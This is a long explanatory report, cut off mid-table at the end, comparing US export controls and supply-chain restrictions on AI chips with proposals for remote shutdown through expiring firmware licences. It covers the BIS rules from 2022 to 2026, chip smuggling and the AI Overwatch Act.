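# Remote shutdown of AI chips compared with export controls and supply-chain restrictions

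## What a supplier can control before and after a chip is sold

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips, and a handful of companies design and manufacture nearly all the advanced ones. To limit another country's use of these chips, a government with authority over the companies can block or restrict sales, as the United States has done since October 2022 with advanced chips bound for China. It can also require the companies to build in a way to stop the chips from working after delivery.

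Restricting chip sales is established law, but remote shutdown of AI chips exists so far only in designs, proposals and suspicions. No maker or government is publicly known to have shut down an AI chip after it was sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty hardware controls by how ready they are. It lists export controls as already deployable and remote disablement as still needing research and development.

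### AI chips and the companies that make them

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic inside AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for high-end data-centre chips, not the processors in phones and laptops. The H100, a well-known example from the American company Nvidia, has 80 billion transistors and costs about $25,000. Training and running an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of such chips, wired together in a building with its own heavy power and cooling equipment.

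According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, a leading AI chip needs a logic die, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. The memory comes in stacks that feed data to the die at great speed. Packaging joins the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that the die and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections.

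Each stage of AI chip production depends on very few firms. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on other companies to make them, chiefly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication and also dominates packaging. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Design is a little less concentrated. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia chips supplied over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's own chips making up much of the rest.

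Newcomers struggle to enter the chip industry because money alone does not quickly buy the capability they need. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Making a chip can involve more than a thousand process steps and, for some products, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). A factory also needs a complete line of compatible machines, service engineers and spare parts, so a buyer who obtains one crucial machine may still be unable to produce anything.

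Spare capacity at one stage of chip production does little to relieve a shortage at another. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. A country cut off from packaging or memory that year could not have made up the loss with extra logic dies.

### Why concentration gives governments power

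A government can restrict access to chips more easily than to ideas because chips are physical objects. A chip's maker can decline to deliver it, and its holder can keep others from using it. But anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

A government can withhold supplies when it has jurisdiction over a supplier that buyers cannot replace. The United States has this power over chip design, design software and much of the manufacturing equipment; Taiwan over fabrication and packaging; South Korea over memory; Japan over wafers and several chemicals; and the Netherlands over ASML. Marciniak objects to calling this supremacy. The objection is sound, because none of these countries could make an advanced AI chip alone. American designers depend on Asian factories,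 which depend on American, Dutch and Japanese equipment.

The power also wears away with use. A country that loses access to foreign chips has every reason to stockpile and to build up its own industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, after a pause in official Nvidia sales there. (The comparison uses rated speed, which may flatter Huawei's chips in practice.)

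Remote shutdown would also rely on chip production being concentrated in a few countries. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that a small number of allied countries could together ensure that every cutting-edge AI chip had built-in controls. If production spread outside that group, buyers could choose chips without the controls.

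### Controlling the sale, the supplies and the location

An export control is a legal rule that forbids or sets conditions on the sale or transfer of goods, software or services abroad. The usual condition is an export licence, which is a government's permission for a particular transaction. American export controls cover weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). One country's controls do little if buyers can get the same goods from another, so allies' cooperation matters a great deal.

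Export controls work at the point of sale and become less effective afterwards. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that chips can be resold or moved after export. Moving controlled goods to a forbidden buyer or place after an apparently lawful sale is called diversion. American law still applies to a foreign reseller who diverts chips, but Nvidia is not liable for the reseller's conduct unless it had "knowledge" of the plan, a standard that includes a duty to investigate warning signs. Punishing the reseller also does not recover the chips. A customer who cannot import chips may be able to rent them over a network in a third country, and restricting that remote access requires a separate rule.

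A supply-chain restriction withholds the machines, materials, parts, updates or servicing that a product or its manufacture needs. Governments often impose one through an export control, so the two overlap in law. A ban on chipmaking machines targets a country's ability to make its own chips, which a ban on finished chips leaves intact. Withholding parts and servicing can also affect equipment the buyer already has, but only as fast as that equipment wears out or becomes outdated.

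Location verification checks where a chip is but cannot stop it from running. One method times how long the chip takes to answer servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. Avellar and Grunewald state that methods like this detect violations but do not enforce anything by themselves, so someone still has to investigate and act.

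### Remote shutdown, by command or by expiry

Remote shutdown, popularly called a "kill switch", lets someone other than the owner disable or sharply slow hardware after delivery. Slowing counts because it can have nearly the same effect as disabling. Ansari describes one proposal that would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance.

Shutdown by command stops a device when it receives an "off" signal. Remotely erasing a stolen phone works this way, and it fails if the thief keeps the phone offline. Shutdown by expiry stops a device unless someone renews its permission to run, much as subscription software stops when the subscription lapses. Cutting a chip's connection therefore protects it from a shutdown command, but a chip that depends on renewal will stop when its permission expires.

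*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes that chips stop working when their permission expires, because a seller has no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. A failed network or a fault at the office that issues renewals can therefore stop lawful users' chips too. Petrie's remedy is to make each permission last long enough, for example several days, for someone to restore contact or bring the renewal on a storage device. A longer permission protects better against accidents but makes shutdown slower.

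A usage licence is a cryptographically signed message that permits a chip to run for a set time or a set number of operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likens it to a temporary password. It is separate from an export licence, which concerns a sale. The authoriser is whoever holds the keys used to issue usage licences, whether a maker, a government or several parties acting jointly.

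### Firmware, keys and signatures

Firmware is low-level software that is stored on a device, starts its hardware and controls its basic functions. A maker can change how a chip behaves by issuing new firmware, without changing its circuits. Several proposals for remote shutdown depend on this ability.

A public key and a private key are a matched pair of very large numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret but can share the public key with anyone, because working out the private key from the public one is impractical with present methods. A chip can check licences with only the public key stored on it, so an attacker who takes the chip apart would not find the private key needed to make new licences.

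A digital signature is data that the owner of a private key computes from a message using that key. The signature does not hide the message, but it lets anyone with the matching public key confirm who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government's specification, gives these checks as the purpose of the technique.

Advanced chips already use some of the tools that remote shutdown would need. The H100, for example, uses keys installed during manufacture to check at start-up that its firmware has a valid signature, which blocks altered firmware. A working shutdown system would also need a licence check that could withstand attempts to bypass it by a highly motivated owner with a laboratory.

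### An illustrative example

Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips and retires a fifth of its stock each year. These numbers are invented, but they imply an average working life of five years, which Petrie also uses in calculations. Under these assumptions, three policies give very different results.

| Time | Perfect sales ban | Sales ban with smuggling | Refusal of usage licences |
|---|---|---|---|
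| Start | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| After 1 year | 80,000 | 90,000 | 0 |
| After 2 years | 64,000 | 82,000 | 0 |
| After 3 years | 51,200 | 75,600 | 0 |

Under a perfect sales ban, no new chips arrive, and half the existing ones are still running after three years. In the smuggling case, 10,000 chips arrive at the end of each year. The country then has 90,000 chips after the first year (80,000 of its original chips plus 10,000 smuggled ones) and 82,000 after the second (72,000 of those 90,000 plus another 10,000). The stock keeps shrinking but never falls below 50,000, the level at which smuggling replaces every chip the country retires.

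In the last column, every chip needs a 30-day usage licence, and the authoriser stops renewing the licences. All the chips, including smuggled ones, stop working within 30 days if the mechanism works.

Besides resistance to tampering, that proviso requires that the authoriser know which chips to refuse and that the chips have the mechanism. A smuggled chip whose paperwork places it with a front company in a third country might go on receiving licences. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), an earlier proposal by Petrie, would use a firmware update to add the mechanism to chips already sold, but an owner who expects a shutdown has good reason not to install the update. Building the mechanism into new hardware is slow. CNAS estimated that it would take leading firms 18 months to four years, and Ansari reports that it would take a further four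 years before enough chips in use had it.

The table also understates the effect of a sales ban, because it counts chips in one country while the rest of the world keeps buying. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would mean roughly 36-fold growth over three years. Even a ban that some chips evade may therefore be enough for a government that wants a rival to fall behind, but it will not be enough to stop a particular dangerous use within a month.

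### Four questions to ask of any such tool

A control can act on new deliveries or on installed stock, meaning the chips that a country or company already has. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. Together these estimates suggest that a ban on new sales would leave Chinese companies with roughly a million H100-equivalents still running, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

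The supplier's government decides whether to impose an export control, acting under its own law and often under pressure from its allies. The authoriser decides whether to shut down a chip remotely, and a maker that holds the keys may have to obey the government of the country where it is based. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, ahead of any technical one, because many states will not accept a single foreign party holding that power.

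A government normally publishes its export rules, but a shutdown circuit is much harder for a buyer to find. Each of the licence-checking circuits in Petrie's design would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, about one two-millionth of the number in an H100. Buyers who distrust a supplier therefore cannot easily confirm that a chip has no such circuit, and an honest supplier will have trouble proving it.

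A government can lift a sales ban in a day, but the buyer does not get back the years lost to the ban and may have moved to another supplier by then. A refused usage licence looks easier to reverse, since the authoriser need only issue a new one, provided it still has the private key. If the authoriser lost every copy of the key, nobody could restart the chips, including those whose owners had done nothing wrong.

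## US export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sets American export controls on AI chips. It has rewritten them repeatedly since October 2022, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them, but the steps of a sale have stayed much the same. Suppose that in December 2026 Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200 chips to an internet company in Shanghai. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory.

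### Classifying the chip

Nvidia first has to work out where the H200 belongs on the government's list of controlled goods. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The main test is a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which measures how much arithmetic it can do:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Many AI chips can do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so both usually give the same score. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

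The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion, which gives it a TPP of about 2,400. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall into the most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the threshold.

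If the rule used only a TPP threshold, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from many small chips that each fell just short of 4,800. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 still falls under 3A090.a if its performance density is at least 5.92. A second, less strict category has a main threshold of 2,400 TPP. Nvidia evidently designed the H20 to fall just outside both categories, with a TPP of 2,368 before rounding and a performance density of about 2.9.

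| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP (rounded) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data to the chip. The H20 has more of it than the H100. How fast a chip runs a trained AI model often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed, so a chip with a low TPP can still be very useful.

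### Checking the destination and the buyer

China is in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list has more than 20 members, including Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Nvidia needs an export licence to ship an H200 to any of them.

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the buyer's ownership as well as its address. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. The Shanghai company therefore cannot avoid the requirement by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore. After BIS stopped enforcing a later rule, some exporters doubted that this requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming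 that it did (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026).

Nvidia must also check that no party to the sale is a military user or appears on the government's lists of restricted organisations. These checks depend on the paperwork being accurate, so a front company with a plausible address and no visible Chinese owner can pass them.

### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

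TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the finished chip could travel to Shanghai without entering the United States. The United States claims authority over the chip through the foreign direct product rule. This rule extends US export law to certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if they come from a factory whose essential equipment is a product of that technology or software.

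Advanced chip factories use American design software and manufacturing equipment, so the rule can cover even chips designed by non-American companies. Foreign factories have a reason to comply because they would otherwise risk losing the American machines, software and servicing they need to operate. The export control on chips therefore depends partly on the threat of a supply-chain restriction.

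Older American rules also cover foreign-made products that contain more than a minimum share of controlled American parts. The direct product rule goes further and can cover a chip that contains no American parts.

### Applying for the licence

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have reviewed Nvidia's application under a "presumption of denial" and almost certainly refused it. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) changed this to case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and must already have been on sale in the United States. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily, while AMD's MI325X only just qualifies. Nvidia's B200, from its newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both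 limits.

Several of the conditions protect American customers. Nvidia must certify that the sale will not delay any American order for advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve Americans. Its total exports of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to American users since the product's launch.

In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) cite an estimate that the policy's cap would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. That would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that Tang and Tran expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. The cap will not grow much further, because it rises only while Americans keep buying H200s, and American data centres are already retiring theirs.

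Nvidia must also describe the security of the building that will house the chips and how the Shanghai company will check the identity of anyone who uses them. If the company plans to rent the chips out, Nvidia must list intended remote users with headquarters or parent companies in China, Russia and six other places. The company must also agree not to share model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) with anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS approves.

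Finally, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment on American soil to confirm that the chips are no faster than Nvidia stated. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, so Nvidia must first bring the chips there from Taiwan. This detour also subjects them to a 25% tariff, as Tang and Tran explain, so the US government earns money from each sale it approves.

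The January 2026 rule is stricter about chips that stay outside China. If the same Shanghai company wanted H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS would still presume denial.

### After delivery

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a licence holder who wilfully breaks the conditions can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. BIS can separately impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction and bar the offender from dealing in American exports. At $25,000 a chip, roughly the price of an H100, the Shanghai order would be worth $250 million, and the civil penalty could reach $500 million.

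These penalties are a serious deterrent for Nvidia but a much weaker one for a buyer in Shanghai with no property in the United States, whose main risk is losing access to later shipments. Tang and Tran doubt that American officials could audit compliance with the conditions once the chips are in China, where a buyer can move them or hide the real user behind a shell company. If the Shanghai company handed its H200s to a military laboratory, BIS could punish people and refuse the next order, but the 10,000 chips would keep working.

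### How the rules changed

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it cited China's effort to modernise its military, including by using civilian technology. The original threshold covered only chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by lawfully selling the A800 and H800 to China. These chips kept nearly all the arithmetic speed of its best chips but exchanged data more slowly.

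A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped connection speed as a criterion and added a performance density test. The changes took effect in November 2023 and ended sales of the H800 to China, although the H800s already there kept working. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new thresholds.

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend the controls worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import, and countries such as China remained barred from buying them. The rule also introduced the first controls on the weights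 of some advanced AI models. Industry and several partner countries objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

A chip below the published thresholds could still be restricted, as happened with Nvidia's H20. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales at once. The government changed its position in July, and Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant the licences. In January 2026 BIS made it possible for Nvidia to sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP.

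### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. This advice left Chinese companies the option of renting chips abroad. By early 2026, Tang and Tran were describing rented computing as the easiest route for companies trying to get around the controls.

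Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, a small fraction of what training an advanced model typically takes.

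A low threshold makes it harder to evade the rule by splitting up the work. Members of the working group behind Tang and Tran's memo had warned that a customer might divide one large job among about ten clusters of chips, each too small to attract attention. BIS also adds up the computing power of data centres that are linked and operate as one. A customer could still rent from many unconnected operators, but training one model across them would be slow and awkward.

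The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Johnson quotes the Commerce Department's reason, a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will divert the chips. The rule formally repealed most of the 2025 tier system.

BIS gave data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue doing so, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster consider some of BIS's claims about the legal position of these existing arrangements open to challenge. BIS cannot turn off chips that are already in a Malaysian data centre, but it can threaten to block the operator from getting more.

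That threat works on an operator that wants to keep growing with American chips. The operator can cut off a Chinese customer immediately, because cloud companies already measure each customer's use and control who can log in. A customer who rents chips is therefore in much the same position as the owner of a chip that needs a usage licence, except that the rented chip needs no modification.

### The AI Overwatch Act

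BIS can change most of this by issuing another rule. The January 2026 loosening took effect on the day it was published, without a public comment period. Some members of Congress want to limit that power. Their main proposal is the AI Overwatch Act, led in the Senate by Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana.

The Act would forbid sales of the most advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) describes these as Blackwell-class chips. BIS already has a presumption of denial for licences to export such chips, so little would change immediately, but the administration could no longer lift the ban by itself during that time.

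For less advanced chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access. It would also have to license exports individually instead of giving blanket approval, according to the summary in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026).

As of 9 December 2026, the Act was not law. It is part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual bill that sets American defence policy. The House passed its version of that bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Negotiators then combined it with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, and the committee released the agreed text on 8 December (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Both chambers still had to pass that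 text and send it to the president. The Business Times expected Congress to do so within days.

The same text contains the Chip Security Act, which covers checking where chips are, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. Congress has dropped chip controls from a defence bill at a late stage before. In 2025 it removed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese buyers, after Nvidia led a campaign against it with White House support.

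### Smuggling

Nobody knows how many controlled chips have reached China illegally. Prosecutions cover only the schemes prosecutors uncover, and much of what they have made public remains unproven.

In March 2026 US prosecutors announced an indictment alleging a scheme to divert AI servers to China, involving about $2.5 billion of equipment. At $25,000 a chip, that sum would buy at most 100,000 H100s, since the price of a server also covers its other components. An indictment contains only allegations, so the figure does not establish how many chips were smuggled.

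Prosecutors are also still examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, took part in smuggling Nvidia products to China. The Business Times reports that a federal indictment alleges the company helped divert technology there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, but only some of those chips may have gone to China.

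In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). This concedes that smuggling happens and that Nvidia's own checks do not prevent it. But Huang said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so.

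SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, gives a much larger estimate. Its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to a short news item, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million of them. Epoch AI's figures suggest Chinese companies held about that many at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Even if the true amount is half of SemiAnalysis's estimate, smuggling would still have added substantially to China's supply. But this is one firm's estimate, and the court cases made public so far account for far fewer chips.

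### The case that the controls slow China

China has much less AI computing power than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same energy.

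The comparison is good evidence of a chip shortage in China but weaker evidence that the ban on chip sales caused it. Separate controls on chipmaking machines also limit Huawei's production, and SpaceX might have built the larger site anyway. Still, Chinese companies eagerly bought Nvidia's best chips before October 2022, and they would very likely own more of them today if they had been free to buy them.

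Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory that makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. This is according to unnamed sources in a November 2026 article in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If this prediction is accurate, the new remote-access rule could slow Moonshot considerably. It would also mean that the earlier controls had been much less effective than they looked, since renting chips abroad had allowed Moonshot to release models about twice as often as it otherwise could.

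The rule had some commercial effect almost immediately. By 5 December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since BIS issued the rule. Some of that business may move to operators that obtain licences, or to chips inside China.

### The case that they do not

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank, argues that chip controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because smuggling is profitable and booming demand makes it harder to police. The more important reason is that developers can make up for missing chips with better methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals, which Chatham House attributes to using less memory and training on artificially generated data.

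DeepSeek's success partly reflects a threshold in the 2022 rule that let very capable chips through. The company reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with that rule. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but argues that this matters less than American officials think.

American companies can also use more efficient AI methods, and can apply them to many more chips. If the United States and China become more efficient at the same rate, the country with more chips keeps its lead. Efficiency gains therefore do little to weaken the case for export controls if the aim is to stay ahead.

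It matters much more if the aim is to keep another country from gaining a particular dangerous ability. Suppose the computing power needed for that ability falls to a third of its previous level every year. A country with a ninth of the leader's chips would then reach it two years after the leader, even if it never obtained another chip. (The rate is invented, but any steady improvement gives the same kind of result.) In that case export controls give governments time to prepare defences or reach an agreement, and have to be judged by how governments use it.

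American officials have not settled on an aim for the controls. Tang and Tran ask whether the goal is to cap China's abilities, slow their growth or only influence how China develops them. Sales of the H200 fit poorly with a cap, since they raise the computing power available to China. Supporters of the sales have a different purpose. Huang told the Senate that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is "built on American technology", and selling to China would help keep its developers dependent on Nvidia.

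Tang and Tran think the H200 policy is failing on those terms too. Chinese regulators have reportedly approved imports selectively, in some cases only for companies that also buy Chinese chips, so that the H200s fill a temporary shortage while domestic production grows. Each condition the US adds gives the regulators more reason to do this, because a customer that must report its users to Washington will prefer a supplier without that requirement.

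## A firmware licence that expires unless renewed

BIS cannot switch off a chip that has already reached China. In January 2024 two American research organisations, CNAS and RAND, proposed chips that would stop working unless someone renewed their permission to run. CNAS published its proposal on 8 January and called the permission an "operating license". RAND published ten days later and used the term "offline licensing", which other researchers have since adopted. That April, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) developed the idea into a design for chips already on sale, with no change to their circuits.

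When BIS tightened the chip controls in October 2023, it invited proposals for technical features that would limit the training of AI models with dangerous abilities. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) quotes BIS as saying that chips with such features "could then be exempted" from the controls. Supporters of offline licensing therefore hoped that it would allow some sales that the US government would otherwise refuse.

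### How a chip would use its licence

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes three parts of RAND's proposal: a licence that sets how much work a chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a mechanism that stops or slows the chip at the limit. In Petrie's version, the licence is a small file containing the chip's device number, the licence's serial number and an allowance measured in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which an H100 would use in about six days.

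The process would run as follows:

1. The chip starts up and checks that its firmware has the maker's signature.
2. It searches its memory for an unused licence. The licence must contain the right device number, a serial number higher than any the chip has used before, and a signature that matches the authoriser's public key.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally. The meter counts down with each clock cycle.
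4. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and searches for another licence. If it finds none, it sends a message requesting one and does no more calculations.
5. The owner passes the request to the authoriser, who decides whether the owner may still use the chip. If so, the authoriser signs a new licence, the owner loads it, and the chip checks it and resumes work.

The device number prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the serial number stops a chip from reusing a licence. A careful owner can keep the chip from halting by storing several licences in advance. Switching off the power wastes the rest of the current licence, so a data centre with unreliable electricity would need more licences than one with a steady supply.

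The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, opposes offline licensing, but its criticism includes a clear example of what the system is for. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* (March 2024), Castro supposes that Nvidia sells 10,000 chips to an Indian company, which resells them to a Chinese firm. Nvidia or the US government could then refuse further licences for those chips. If the company had resold only some of them, the authoriser could refuse licences for those and keep the rest running, but it would first have to find out which ones had been resold.

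### Renewal without an internet connection

The licensing is "offline" because the chip needs no permanent link to the authoriser. An owner can request a licence by email or through a website on another computer, then carry the file to the chip on a storage device. This suits data centres that keep their most sensitive machines on a network with no outside connection.

Companies already license software this way. Nvidia's virtual-GPU software divides a chip among several users, and customers can license it with a file on a machine that has no network connection. That licence covers only the software, and the chip works without it.

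Petrie also describes a version for chips that have no secure place to record which licences they have used. Each time such a chip started up, it would generate a request containing fresh random data and accept only a reply signed for that request, so an old reply could not be reused. Every restart would therefore need a new exchange with the authoriser, which would be burdensome for an owner of 10,000 disconnected chips.

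Signing the licences would take little computing power. If the world's AI chips amounted to 20 million H100s and each needed a new licence every 30 days, the authoriser would have to sign about eight a second, which one ordinary server could manage. Deciding who should receive them is much harder. Petrie thinks a regulator should probably decide, because a chipmaker might avoid refusing a customer for fear of bad publicity. The chipmaker could still deliver the licences through its existing servers.

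The maker would still have considerable power. In Petrie's design the authoriser's public key is part of the firmware, which only the maker can sign. The maker could therefore issue new firmware that accepted a different authoriser's licences or needed no licence. If the authoriser lost its private key, the maker could get the chips running again with firmware containing a new public key. But a foreign buyer would have to trust the maker as well as the authoriser.

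### The hardware it needs

Petrie's design depends on three features of the chip, including firmware verification and rollback protection. Firmware verification checks the maker's signature at start-up, which keeps the owner from loading firmware without the licence check. Rollback protection blocks older firmware, which has a genuine signature but no licence check. The chip stores the lowest version number it will accept, and that number can only go up.

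The remaining feature is secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off and is difficult for the owner to change. The chip needs it to store its device number and record which licences it has used. Petrie suggests keeping the record in one-way electronic fuses, but estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, monthly renewal over five years would take about 60 fuses and weekly renewal about 260, not counting restarts. A chip with few spare fuses would need longer-lasting licences, which would make shutdown slower.

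The H100 appears to have all three features. Nvidia's product brief, which Petrie quotes, describes firmware verification and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the H100 must also have secure memory, because rollback protection needs somewhere safe to store the version number, but could not establish how much of that memory is free. The H200 uses the same processor and should have the same features. CNAS says more loosely that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have "many of the features" needed.

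Ansari reports that the H100 also has counters that track its work, including arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power consumption. However, Nvidia designed these counters to find faults, and they would be a weak basis for a system that an owner wanted to cheat.

An owner with physical possession of a chip may be able to defeat firmware-based protection. Petrie accepts this but argues that doing so might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. In a later design, Petrie builds the licence check into the chip's circuits for greater protection.

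CNAS suggested starting modestly, by using the firmware version as an extra precaution on exports that the government already planned to allow to countries with a high risk of diversion. The next step would be chips that visibly show tampering, so that inspectors could catch owners who interfered with them. This would be less of a deterrent to a government that does not mind being caught than to owners who do.

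### How long a licence lasts

Suppose that a licence counts arithmetic operations instead of clock cycles, and that a chip can do 10^15 of them a second, roughly the speed of an H100. There are 2,592,000 seconds in 30 days, so a licence for 30 days at full speed would allow:

10^15 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 operations

Chips rarely run at full speed for long, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. A licence that lasts 30 days at full speed would last 30 ÷ 0.4 = 75 days at 40% of full speed.

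| Average use | Time until the licence runs out |
|---|---|
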